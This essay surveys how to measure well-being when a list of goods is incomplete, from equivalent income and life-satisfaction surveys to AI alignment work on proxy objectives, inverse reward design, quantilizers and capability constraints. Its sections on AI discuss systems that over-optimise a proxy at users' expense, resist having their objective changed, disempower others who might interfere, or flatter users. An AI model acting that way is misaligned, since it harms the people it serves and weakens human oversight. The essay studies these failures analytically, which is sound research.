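Some goods may be worth more than any amount of certain others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a soul in heaven who must choose between a fulfilling human life of eighty years and the life of an oyster, which has very faint pleasures but can last as long as the soul likes. Suppose each human year is worth 1,000 units and each oyster year a hundredth of a unit. The human life is then worth 80,000 units, so by simple addition the oyster's life is better once it lasts more than eight million years. Many people say they would choose the human life however long the oyster lived, though some accept the arithmetic. John Stuart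 Mill thought that some pleasures, such as reading Shakespeare, are by nature more valuable than any amount of basic animal pleasure.

An index can allow for this without abandoning numbers. If $t$ is the oyster's lifespan in years, the index could value its life at

$$50{,}000 \times \frac{t}{t + 1{,}000{,}000}$$

Every extra year of oyster life adds something, but the total never reaches 50,000, so no length of oyster life equals the human one. However, the cap only prevents oyster pleasure from matching the whole human life, not part of it. Losing ten human years subtracts 10,000 units, and 250,000 years of oyster pleasure would make up for that. To rule out such partial trades, the index would have to rank the superior good strictly first, which would be open to Sen's objection to ranking nourishment strictly above shelter.

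Another possibility is that no good ranks above another and they share no common measure. The *Introduction to New Natural Law Theory*, on the website Natural Law, Natural Rights, and American Constitutionalism, attributes this view to Finnis and other "new natural law" theorists. *Does Finnis Get Natural Rights for Everyone* quotes Finnis as calling each basic form of good "fundamental, underived, irreducible". If he is right, a life devoted to scholarship may be neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as one devoted to friends. No single index could represent such a comparison, because two numbers are always either equal or one is larger. Finnis's list would then be unsuitable as something to maximize, even if it were complete. A government with one budget for libraries and youth clubs would still have to divide the money, but it couldn't claim to have calculated the right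 division.

Fardell (2022), in *Well-Being as Need Satisfaction*, discusses commitments to a particular vocation, community or relationship, which people often regard as irreplaceable in their own lives. Fardell criticises the common assumption that well-being comes in generic amounts, so that one thing can replace another without loss if it yields the same amount. Ben's case shows how this assumption could fail even with friendship on the list. If he moves to the distant city and in two years makes as many good friends as he left behind, his friendship score returns to its old level. But he has still lost those particular friends, and the list doesn't count that loss.

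Fardell accepts that people can choose and give up many of their careers and projects, and reserves the word "commitment" for those that are less subject to a person's will. Other people may find it hard to tell which of Ben's attachments are of this kind, and Ben himself might find out only after he has moved. If some are, a list of general goods can't be complete for him, because he needs some things that hardly anybody else does.

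### The claim that values are too complex to list

Early writers on AI safety worried about a machine powerful enough to carry out any objective literally. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) argued that human values are complex and hard to specify, so giving such a machine a simple goal is dangerous. They asked readers to imagine a genie that will return in fifty years, demand a set of moral principles and then enforce them exactly, everywhere and for ever. If told to maximise pleasure, the genie might fill the universe with tiny minds that each repeat a single pleasant experience. If told to minimise suffering, it could do so by painlessly killing everyone.

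These examples are persuasive against objectives that consist of a single good, but they don't show how many goods a satisfactory objective would need. Five might be enough, or any finite list might be too short.

Muehlhauser and Helm also cited a psychology experiment in which researchers showed men two photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. The researchers then sometimes used sleight of hand to give a man the photograph he had rejected. Very few men noticed, and the rest explained why they preferred that face. A man might praise the woman's smile, for example, when the woman he had chosen looked solemn. Other studies they cited suggested that the brain values things through several processes at once, and relative to a shifting reference point.

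This is evidence that people are poor at reporting their reasons, so a list drawn up by asking them may well be wrong, but it isn't evidence that the correct list is very long. Muehlhauser and Helm thought that people's values might become simpler and more consistent with more knowledge and reflection. Their argument therefore doesn't establish the strong claim that human values are too complex for anyone ever to enumerate. Their more modest claim, that nobody has yet written a list that would be safe to give the genie, fits the disagreements among Finnis, Griffin, Fletcher and Sher.

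When the paper was written, its authors also expected designers to write a machine's goals explicitly. They considered letting a machine learn ethics from examples, but thought it too likely to generalise wrongly. Developers have since come to rely heavily on learned objectives, such as reward models. These don't require anyone to write out the whole list, but someone has to find out what the model has learned to reward.

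Muehlhauser and Helm recommended looking to the preferences people would have under better conditions, rather than to a list of goods. They didn't claim to know whose preferences to use, how to work out the improved versions, or whether different people's improved preferences would converge.

### Letting people supply the weights

Welfare economists had turned to preferences much earlier, for practical reasons. Arthur Pigou, writing in 1920, thought that welfare consisted of states of consciousness. He needed a way to measure welfare, and proposed doing so in money, by way of people's desires. According to Heathwood, later economists came to see satisfying preferences as well-being itself rather than a sign of it.

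Preferences seem to solve the problem of completeness, because people can want anything. If Ben compares his present life with his life after the move, he can consider friends, weather, the walk to work and things he couldn't put into words, without anyone having to list them for him.

But a person's preferences can also leave out things that would be good for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood. Offered the chance to become a cook or a gardener outside the monastery, he chooses to stay because he has no idea what either life would be like. One of them might have been better for him. Kaplow's appeal to what people would want if fully informed helps in principle, but someone has to know what the monk is missing to inform him, and people who write lists of goods face the same difficulty.

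Information can also change people so much that their informed preferences no longer suit them as they are. Griffin observed that he might want caviar if he had learned to appreciate it, but that giving it to him now would not benefit him. Heathwood discusses a common repair, asking what a fully informed Griffin would want for his uninformed self. But the informed Griffin might despise his uninformed self and wish him ill. If we stipulate that he wants only what is good for his uninformed self, we define a person's good in terms of itself.

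Preferences can also count too much. Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but causes a powerful desire for more of it every morning, with a free and unlimited supply. If well-being were the number of strong desires satisfied, taking up the drug would make a person better off. Muehlhauser and Helm feared a similar result on a larger scale. If a machine were told to maximise the satisfaction of desires, the easiest method might be to rewire people so that they wanted only to lie on the ground.

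### Equivalent income

Economists have a measure that avoids counting satisfied desires and uses each person's own ranking of different situations. A person's *equivalent income* is the income that, with everything else on the list at a reference level, she would find exactly as good as her actual situation. Adler and Decancq define it by the condition

$$(y, b)\ \ I\ \ (y^*, \tilde{b})$$

Here $y$ is her actual income, $b$ is what she has of the other attributes, and $\tilde{b}$ is the reference level of those attributes. The symbol $I$ means she is indifferent between the two situations, and $y^*$ is her equivalent income.

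Suppose Elena has an income of 30,000 dollars and poor health, and the reference level is full health. Her equivalent income is the income at which she would be equally content if she were healthy. If that is 22,000 dollars, she would pay up to 8,000 to be well. Farid has the same illness and an income of 26,000 dollars, but the illness bothers him less, and his equivalent income is 24,000.

The weight on health differs from person to person. The illness counts for 8,000 dollars in Elena's case and 2,000 in Farid's, because those are the amounts each would give up. The result can conflict with dominance. Elena has more income than Farid and the same health, yet she is worse off by this measure.

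| | Actual situation | Equivalent income, if the reference is full health | Equivalent income, if the reference is poor health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elena | 30,000, poor health | 22,000 | 30,000 |
| Farid | 26,000, poor health | 24,000 | 26,000 |

The last column shows why economists argue about the reference level. If the planner uses poor health as the reference, both people are already at it, so their equivalent incomes equal their actual incomes and Elena comes out ahead. Neither person has changed how they rank different situations, but who is worse off depends partly on the reference level, which someone has to choose.

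Adler and Decancq report an argument by the economists Marc Fleurbaey and Erik Schokkaert for using full health as the reference. If nobody is ill, it seems fair to compare people by income alone, without asking how much they would mind an illness they don't have. If Elena and Farid are both healthy and each earn 24,000, they are equally well off by that standard. With poor health as the reference, Farid's equivalent income is 26,000 and Elena's is above 30,000, so she would count as much better off only because she dreads illness more.

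This argument works well for health, where everyone agrees which end of the scale is best. It is harder to apply to leisure, because some people want long holidays and others get bored. One proposal is to set each person's reference level at the amount she likes best. Other measures in the same family raise similar disputes. One compares people by the income they would need, at fixed reference prices, to buy a bundle as good as their own, but political freedom and friendship have no market prices on which to base the reference prices.

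Choosing full health as the reference also has the uncomfortable consequence that someone with 200,000 dollars and a minor ailment could have a lower equivalent income than Farid, if they would give up nearly everything to be rid of the ailment. A poor and ill man who has become resigned to his illness would pay little to recover, so his illness would barely lower his equivalent income. Both cases would require some correction of preferences.

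A planner who maximizes equivalent income may also have a reason to manipulate people's preferences. If the planner persuaded Elena that her health didn't matter, her equivalent income would rise from 22,000 to 30,000, though she would be just as ill and no richer. The Deference Principle doesn't forbid this, because it applies only to comparisons between lives with the same preferences. The planner would need a separate rule against such manipulation.

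### Preferences over a short list

In practice, equivalent income can leave goods out as easily as any other index. It needs a bundle of attributes, and Adler and Decancq concede that there is no rigorous account of how many to include. People's preferences determine the weights only of attributes in the bundle, so goods left out of it get no weight.

Suppose Ben is healthy, earns 30,000 dollars and sees his friends as much as he likes. In the distant city he would earn 36,000 but have no friends, which he would find as good as earning 25,000 where he is. If the bundle includes friendship, with the amount he likes as the reference level, moving lowers his equivalent income from 30,000 to 25,000, so a planner who wanted to raise it would not move him. If the bundle contains only income and health, moving raises his equivalent income to 36,000, and the planner has the same reason to send him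 as before. She has deferred to his view of how income compares with health, but has not taken into account how much he values friendship.

Letting Ben decide for himself would avoid the mistake, since he would consider his whole life. But people can't each choose their own tax system.

Adler and Decancq give a rough hint about what to include. Discussing happiness, they say that if people tend to have strong preferences about some state of mind, including it in the bundle will make a model significantly more accurate. The same reasoning would favour including friendship. But a researcher can apply it only after thinking to ask about friendship, so it helps in choosing among goods already under consideration.

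### Life satisfaction

Life satisfaction surveys are another way to account for goods that nobody has listed. Respondents typically rate how satisfied they are with their lives, all things considered, on a scale from 1 to 10. If Ben moved away from his friends and his rating fell from 8 to 6, the survey would have picked up that loss even though no question mentioned friends.

*Life satisfaction and its discontents* (2025) notes that some philosophers have held that well-being consists of satisfaction with one's life. Most objective list theorists would disagree. According to *The Elements of Well-Being*, a life full of pleasure and satisfied desires could still be poor if it lacked goods such as knowledge, friendship and achievement. For objective list theorists, a satisfaction score is at best a single-number proxy for well-being.

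People also use the scale differently. Temperament, cultural norms, expectations and aspirations all affect their answers. In an example from Adler and Decancq, Anne is an optimist and Bob is a pessimist. They have the same preferences, and both would rather be in Bob's situation, yet Anne reports higher satisfaction. A planner who gave priority to people with the lowest scores would help Bob first, although he and Anne agree that he is better off.

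The choice between life satisfaction and equivalent income can make a large difference to who counts as worst off. Decancq, Fleurbaey and Schokkaert found that the people with the lowest satisfaction scores, on average, spent more, were healthier and had nicer houses than those with the lowest equivalent incomes. Decancq and Dirk Neumann also found that the two measures diverged significantly in a sample of about 20,000 Germans. Neither result proves that satisfaction is the worse measure, since the dissatisfied people might have lacked something that equivalent income left out.

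Researchers can use satisfaction scores without taking them at face value. They assume that each person reports more satisfaction in situations she prefers, and use the answers to estimate how people trade one good for another. Suppose a survey suggests that satisfaction follows the formula

$$S = c + 2\ln(\text{income}) - 0.62 \times \text{ill}$$

where "ill" is 1 for someone in poor health and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is a constant for each person that reflects how she uses the scale. To find Elena's equivalent income, we ask what income would give her the same satisfaction if she were healthy. The constant appears on both sides and cancels out, which leaves

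$$y^* = 30{,}000 \times e^{-0.31} \approx 22{,}000$$

An optimist and a pessimist with her income and illness would get the same answer.

The cancellation works only if a person's constant stays the same when her circumstances change. Suppose people who fall ill gradually come to expect less, and so report satisfaction 0.3 points higher than they otherwise would. The estimated effect of illness would then be 0.32 instead of 0.62, and Elena's equivalent income would be about 25,600 dollars. The measured cost of her illness would fall from 8,000 dollars to 4,400 because ill people had lowered their expectations. Adler and Decancq say it is still an open research question whether reported satisfaction follows people's preferences.

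The correction can also remove the information that made satisfaction useful. If the survey doesn't record friendship, someone with lifelong friends will report high satisfaction year after year with nothing in the data to explain it. The effect of her friendships will be counted as optimism and included in $c$, which then cancels out.

A planner could instead keep the raw scores and watch how each person's answer changes over time. If Ben's equivalent income rose from 30,000 to 36,000 while his satisfaction fell from 8 to 6, she would have reason to think her list was missing something. But his answer might also have fallen because he had begun comparing himself with richer neighbours and his standards had risen. And if she were rewarded for raising the scores, she could do as well by encouraging people to expect less as by improving their lives.

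## Acting on an objective known to be incomplete

The planner might learn from a fall in Ben's satisfaction that her list is missing something, but she wouldn't learn what, and in the meantime she would still need a way to make decisions with a list she knows is incomplete. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study two remedies in the second half of their paper: keeping the robot away from the omitted goods, and changing the list as circumstances change. They keep the assumption under which maximising any incomplete list eventually does harm. They also assume, roughly, that each further unit of a good is worth no more than the last and takes no fewer resources to produce.

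### Holding the omitted goods constant

The simplest rule forbids the robot to change anything that isn't on the list. The human then writes the proxy as her true utility with the omitted goods fixed at their starting levels:

$$\tilde U(s_J) = U(s_J,\, s_K^{(0)})$$

Here $s_J$ stands for the listed attributes and $s_K^{(0)}$ for the starting amounts of the omitted ones. By Proposition 2, every gain in the proxy is then an equal gain in true utility. The proof takes one line, because the two sides of the equation are equal if the omitted attributes never change. The human still has to value the listed goods correctly against one another.

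In the recommender example, this rule prevents any harm but also any improvement. The starting point (1, 1, 7, 7) uses the whole budget, so ad revenue and engagement can't rise while diversity and well-being stay at 7, and true utility stays at 16. The rule does much better when part of the budget is unused. From (1, 1, 5, 5), which uses only 52 of the 100 units, ad revenue and engagement can both rise to 5, which raises true utility from 12 to 20. But if the system starts at (7, 7, 1, 1), the rule keeps diversity and well-being at 1, although users need them most.

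The robot also has to know what to leave alone. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge how hard it is to avoid affecting "a presumably large and unknown set of attributes". Some researchers have therefore tried to penalise change in general. In 2017, Armstrong and Levinstein proposed comparing the likely states of the world with and without the AI system, and penalising the system for the difference. Nobody then has to list friendship, because ending Ben's friendships is a change and is penalised.

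A general penalty also applies to good changes. Suppose the designers of the recommender limit the straight-line distance the system may move from its starting point. The best state, (5, 5, 5, 5), is about 6.3 units away, while (7, 7, 1, 1), which is no better than the start, is 12 units away. A limit of 6.3 would give the best possible result, and a limit of 12 would let the system undo all the gain. The designers can't tell from ad revenue and engagement which limit is right.

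### Switching off, or revising the list

In the other remedy, the human reviews the results of the robot's work at regular intervals. After each review, she keeps the objective, replaces it or switches the robot off.

Reviews alone do not guarantee a good result. Suppose that before the first review the system raises ad revenue from 1 to 1.01 and cuts diversity from 7 to 0. The proxy rises, as the designers asked, but true utility falls from 16 to about 9. In the model, a robot can do this in an arbitrarily short time. Proposition 3 therefore states that a human who wants the best worst-case result should switch the robot off immediately and accept a gain of zero.

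To get a more useful result, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the robot is *efficient*, meaning that it never changes an attribute more than it needs to in order to reach its proxy score. An efficient system could still take resources from diversity, but raising ad revenue to 1.01 would lower diversity only to about 6.999. This is a substantial assumption, and a careless contractor who knocks down a wall to run a cable would not satisfy it.

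By Theorem 3, a human who can list $J$ goods should choose the $J$ with the highest sensitivity, meaning those for which an extra unit of resources raises true utility most. An efficient robot then raises true utility whenever it raises the proxy, as long as it stays close enough to the starting point, because it moves resources from goods where they add less utility to goods where they add more. Farther away, the sensitivities change, and the human has to choose again.

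In the recommender example, an attribute with value $s$ has sensitivity $1/(2s)$, so the scarcest attributes always belong on the list. At (1, 1, 7, 7) those are A and B, so the designers began with the right list, although they chose it because A and B were easier to measure. Past (5, 5, 5, 5), the right list is C and D. If the designers stop or switch lists at that point, users keep the full gain.

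They can do this only if they know that diversity and well-being have become scarce, which they can't learn from ad revenue. Revising the list therefore protects only the omitted goods that they measure. Suppose they can measure diversity but not well-being, and at each review they list the two scarcest of the three goods they can measure. Well-being never gets onto the list, so the system can keep taking from it until the other three goods stand at about 5.8 each and true utility is 17.3.

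The reviews also have to be frequent. If the designers wait until the system has finished maximising A + B, C and D will be at zero, and if they then list C and D and wait again, A and B will be at zero. True utility passes through 20 during each round but ends at 14.1. Under Proposition 4, the robot must move slowly enough that it cannot leave the safe neighbourhood between reviews. The United Nations kept the Millennium Development Goals for well over a decade, which is a long interval by this standard.

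In the model, a later list can reverse whatever an earlier one did, but in the village that piped its spring water to the fields, the farmers already depended on the pipe by the time the women could object. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that the robot must not hinder the human's ability to change its objective.

Progress can stall even when the reviews are perfect. Suppose A, B and C start at 1 and D at about 9.85, and the designers may list only two goods. A, B and C are equally scarce, so whichever two of them the designers list, the system might take resources from the third, where they do just as much good, and leave D alone. Theorem 3 gives no guarantee in this case, although true utility is only 12.8 and could be 20.

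Combining the two remedies solves this. If the human always lists the most and the least sensitive goods, and the robot holds everything else constant, the process converges on the best feasible state (Proposition 5). The example takes three steps when each step is run to completion.

| Goods on the list | A | B | C | D | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9.85 | 12.8 |
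| A and D | 7 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 16 |
| A and B | 5 | 5 | 1 | 7 | 18 |
| C and D | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

A robot can reach the best state with a two-item list if somebody knows the sensitivity of every good at every step and the robot can leave the unlisted goods exactly as they are. But a planner who knew that much about friendship could probably have included it in her index from the start.

### Reading the list as evidence

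A system can also treat a list as evidence of what its author wants. Hadfield-Menell and four colleagues proposed a method for this in 2017, called inverse reward design. The system works out which true objectives would have led a sensible designer to write the list for the situations she had in mind. In other situations, it stays uncertain about what she would want.

Suppose a system has to decide whether to move Ben to the distant city. The move would gain him 5 points through his income. It would also lose him 20 points if friendship matters and none if it doesn't, and the system starts out treating these as equally likely. The planner wrote her index to compare tax rates, which don't affect friendships, so she would have left friendship out whether or not she valued it. Its absence from the index is therefore no evidence about whether it matters, and the odds stay even. The expected effect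 of the move is 5 − 10 = −5 points, so the system leaves Ben where he is.

Now suppose she wrote the index to decide whom to move, and the system assumes that a planner who valued friendship would have forgotten to list it only one time in ten. The probability that friendship matters, given that she left it out, is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 0.09$$

The expected effect is now about +3.2, and the system moves him. If it had assumed that such planners forget half the time, the probability would have been a third and the expected effect −1.7. The result depends on a guess about why people leave things out. People often omit a good because it is hard to measure, as the UN did with violence against women, so a system that treats omission as a sign of indifference will make mistakes.

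The method also works only if friendship is among the things the system can be unsure about. If its model of Ben's life contains only income and health, every objective it considers possible ignores his friends, and it will move him without hesitation.

### Limiting the search

Some designs keep the incomplete list but optimize for it less strongly. In *Quantilizers* (2016), Taylor proposed a system that takes the options a trusted source would ordinarily produce, keeps the best-scoring fraction, and picks one of those at random instead of choosing the highest-scoring option.

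Suppose town officials would ordinarily come up with a thousand proposals, and the one that scores highest on the planner's index does so by breaking up every friendship in town. A maximiser is certain to choose it, while a system that picks at random from the top tenth has a 1 per cent chance of doing so. In general, picking at random from the top fraction $q$ makes any bad outcome at most $1/q$ times as likely as picking at random from all the ordinary options would. This limit holds even if nobody knows what the bad outcome is.

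The protection weakens with use. Over a hundred separate decisions of this kind, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63 per cent. The protection also relies on harm being rare among ordinary options. If nearly all the proposals in the top tenth raise incomes by taking up people's evenings, the system will almost certainly choose one that does. Even moderate optimisation can be too much, as it was for the model trained on medical rubrics.

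A more recent result, Goldilocks' Law (Marklund et al., 2026), also leaves the planner to find the stopping point.

### Objectives that leave some questions open

Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argued in 2018 that systems making high-stakes decisions should not have an objective that ranks every pair of outcomes. The argument starts from population ethics, where the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius and others have proved that no complete ranking can satisfy certain plausible conditions together. One of these proofs runs roughly as follows:

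1. Begin with a hundred people whose lives are excellent, at a welfare level of 100. Raise them to 101 and add a million people at level 1, whose lives are just worth living. Nobody has lost anything, so the result is no worse.
2. Replace this population with an equally large one in which everyone is at level 2. The change removes a great inequality and, if the added group was big enough, the result is at least as good.
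3. Raise everyone from 2 to 3, which is better.
4. But a small population with excellent lives is at least as good as any population, however large, whose lives are barely worth living. So the original hundred people are at least as good as the result of step 3.

The first three steps imply that the last population is better than the first, which contradicts step 4. So a ranking that covers every pair of populations can't be consistent with every step. Eckersley expects similar conflicts among well-being, freedom, knowledge and fairness, though the evidence for those is weaker. Learning the objective from people doesn't avoid the problem, because their answers to a series of comparisons contain the same conflict.

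Eckersley's alternative is to let the objective leave some comparisons undecided. At least two of the four steps have to stay open, because settling any three implies an answer to the fourth. Another version attaches probabilities to the comparisons. Every complete ranking breaks at least one of the four conditions, so the probabilities of breaking them add up to at least 1, and at least one condition has a 25 per cent or greater chance of being broken. For a cycle with $n + 1$ steps, that minimum is $1/(n+1)$.

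A system with an undecided objective still has to choose how to act. Eckersley lists several possibilities, including doing nothing, choosing at random, searching for a clearly better option and asking a human, and admits that none is ideal. If the system can estimate the probability that each option is best, it can take the most likely one when it leads by a set margin, and otherwise ask. For example, if it estimated a 55 per cent chance that moving was better for Ben and a 45 per cent chance that staying was, the 10-point lead would fall short of a 20-point margin, so it would ask.

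This rule considers how likely an option is to be better, but not how much better or worse it could be. Suppose the system assigns a 95 per cent probability to moving being slightly better for Ben and a 5 per cent probability to it ruining his life. Under this rule, the system would move him. A planner who worries about omitted goods should care a great deal about that 5 per cent, so she also needs to estimate how large the possible gains and losses are.

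Uncertainty about how to rank the listed goods also doesn't protect a good that every ranking ignores. A system unsure how to weigh income against leisure will hesitate to lengthen Ben's working hours, but it won't consider the effect on his friendships. To do so, it must give weight to some rankings that include friendship, or at least allow that something unnamed is at stake.

Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents that are certain of their open-ended objectives will nearly always try to disable or disempower others who might get in the way. A second conjecture is that agents with uncertain objectives won't do this unless the others threaten a wide range of objectives. Neither conjecture has a proof, and the second is doubtful because money and control are useful for pursuing income, leisure or friendship. An agent that doesn't know which of these matters most still has a reason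 to acquire money and control.

### Keeping people's options open

A system that can't complete the list could try to leave people able to look after the omitted goods themselves. In a version that Krakovna and colleagues worked on in 2018, the system receives a penalty for making states of the world harder to reach. Empowerment, a related measure, scores how much a person's actions influence what happens next. When each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different results the person can bring about.

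A count of options can rise even when a person loses important ones. Suppose Ben has eight ways to spend an evening, two of them with friends. His empowerment is $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. If a system gives him eight more television channels and takes away both evenings with friends, he has 14 options and his empowerment rises to about 3.8 bits.

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, avoid this by letting the person's own values determine which options matter. They build on Sen's capability sets and ask what an AI system may do to the options of the people it affects. They count adding options as only a weak benefit, because the new ones can be trivial. Their example is a smart speaker that lets someone play music without reaching for a phone.

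They propose two conditions that any permissible interaction must meet. Under Condition 1, someone who has at least one way of living above the threshold for every basic capability must still have one afterwards. (They use Nussbaum's ten capabilities as their example of a basic list.) Condition 2 protects what the person would choose:

$$\forall b \in M(Q, v)\ \ \exists b' \in Q' : v(b') \succeq v(b)$$

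$Q$ and $Q'$ are the person's options before and after the interaction, and $v$ scores each option separately on each of her own aims. $M(Q, v)$ contains her best options in $Q$, those that no other option beats on one aim without doing worse on another. For each of these, $Q'$ must contain an option at least as good on every aim.

Suppose Ben has two aims and three options.

| Option | Work | Friendship |
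|---|---|---|
| Good local job | 6 | 9 |
| Poor local job | 4 | 9 |
| Job in the distant city | 9 | 3 |

His best options are the good local job and the job in the city. A planner may close the poor local job, or replace the good one with a job that scores 7 and 9. She must not close the good local job to get him to move, because neither of the other jobs matches it on both counts. This holds even if her index leaves out friendship, and nobody has to weigh friendship against work.

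London and Heidari assess the options people have before choosing, so Ben remains free to give up his friends by moving. This is an advantage over a system that only tries to keep the number of reachable states high, which would have a reason to discourage him from marrying or adopting a child.

Condition 2 is strict, though. If Ben's two aims don't reduce to a single scale, a planner may not replace his local job with one that scores 12 for work and 8.9 for friendship. A public policy also affects many people, and it will nearly always make somebody's best option slightly worse. If a policy had to meet the condition for each person affected, the condition would block most new roads and taxes. London and Heidari work with one person at a time and largely leave open whose options count, although they would give priority to people whom society has underserved.

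The condition also requires information about the person rather than the list. Somebody must know Ben's considered aims, which may differ from what he wants today. If deprivation has lowered his aims, Condition 2 protects less, and Condition 1 guarantees only the minimum.

A system may override a person's instructions because it has inferred her aims. London and Heidari discuss a case in which a man absorbed in conversation boards the wrong train and his friend pulls him off. They think the friend is justified because he knows where the man wants to go, the man has missed a fact that would change his choice, there is no time to tell him, and the intervention does little harm. The planner who moved Ben could have told him her reasons and let him choose, so her decision does not meet these conditions.

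They also warn that people can come to depend on a system for options that matter to them, which leaves them vulnerable if it fails. An older woman who can live alone only because software plans her meals and shopping has more freedom than before, but she loses it if the software stops working.

### Capability and flourishing as design goals

London and Heidari supply constraints, not an objective to maximise. They note that there is no utility function to optimise, because $v$ gives several scores. They don't currently intend anyone to automate their conditions, and they expect serious ethical and technical difficulties if anyone tries. They want to give AI researchers and ethicists a common vocabulary. They illustrate the model with cases but do not implement it in a working system.

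*A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (Ratti and Graves, 2025) uses Nussbaum's list as a guide for auditing medical AI. An auditor first names the capability that a tool should expand, such as health. She then asks which conversion factors patients need to benefit from the tool, and examines how the designers' technical choices affect people who lack them.

The best evidence that this question is worth asking is a 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues, which Ratti and Graves reinterpret. A widely used American algorithm predicted patients' health risks from what they had spent on care, and wrongly rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick white patients. Spending is a reasonable proxy for need among people who can all get care, but people without insurance, a steady income or a nearby clinic spend little however ill they are. Health was on the algorithm's list, but the proxy mismeasured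 the health of people who lacked these conversion factors.

Ratti and Graves apply the method to an imagined company that uses medical records to choose which people with diabetes should receive prepared meals. If the designers assume that everyone has a freezer and a microwave, the programme won't work for homeless patients. If they use only records that export cleanly, they may drop patients from poorer areas whose records exist as error-prone scans. A missing test result might mean that a patient ignored medical advice, had no transport to the clinic or tested at home. An auditor who asks about conversion factors has a reason to look for each of these mistakes.

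In the audit, the developers first document how they built the tool. Software then flags the passages that bear on conversion factors, and ethicists or social scientists study the results and meet the developers to discuss changes. The software is still only a proposal and the company is fictional, so the case shows how an audit might run but not whether it would catch more errors than an ordinary one. The procedure gives auditors a vocabulary and a set of questions, but it doesn't specify what a system should maximise. Ratti and Graves do suggest at one point that a threshold, such as one nutritious meal a day for everyone, could make the optimisation easier to handle.

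*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) makes a more ambitious proposal. It argues that AI safety research has concentrated on preventing harm, and that developers should also build systems that actively support human flourishing. A model that breaks no rules can still flatter its users or make them dependent on it. The paper's writers include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, writing in a personal capacity.

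They recognize the danger of a short list and conclude that flourishing "cannot be collapsed into a single reward signal". They compare writing a fixed reward for it to drafting a contract that can't cover every case. Instead, they propose letting users and communities choose what a system should aim for, publishing and revising the principles behind it, and spreading oversight among many institutions.

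But Laukkonen and colleagues also want to turn flourishing into metrics that machines can use. Since it takes years to learn whether someone's life has gone better, they suggest quicker signs, such as whether a user feels more autonomous, competent and connected to other people. These signs are useful for checking a system, but developers who trained on them would be maximising a three-item index, which would endanger whatever it left out. For example, a model might make users feel competent by praising them, which is one of the failures the paper hopes to prevent. Laukkonen and colleagues don't explain how developers could train on these signs without creating this problem.

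*Positive Alignment* is a research agenda and reports no experiments. The closest thing to a test it describes is a project in which a representative sample of a thousand people helped draft principles for a language model. The model trained on those principles showed less social bias than before and did equally well on standard benchmarks. This is evidence that the public can help write an objective, but the project didn't measure whether anyone's life went better. Laukkonen and colleagues say that current benchmarks for flourishing mostly score a model's answer to a single question. They call for studies that follow users over time and record whether they become more skilled and independent or come to rely on the system.
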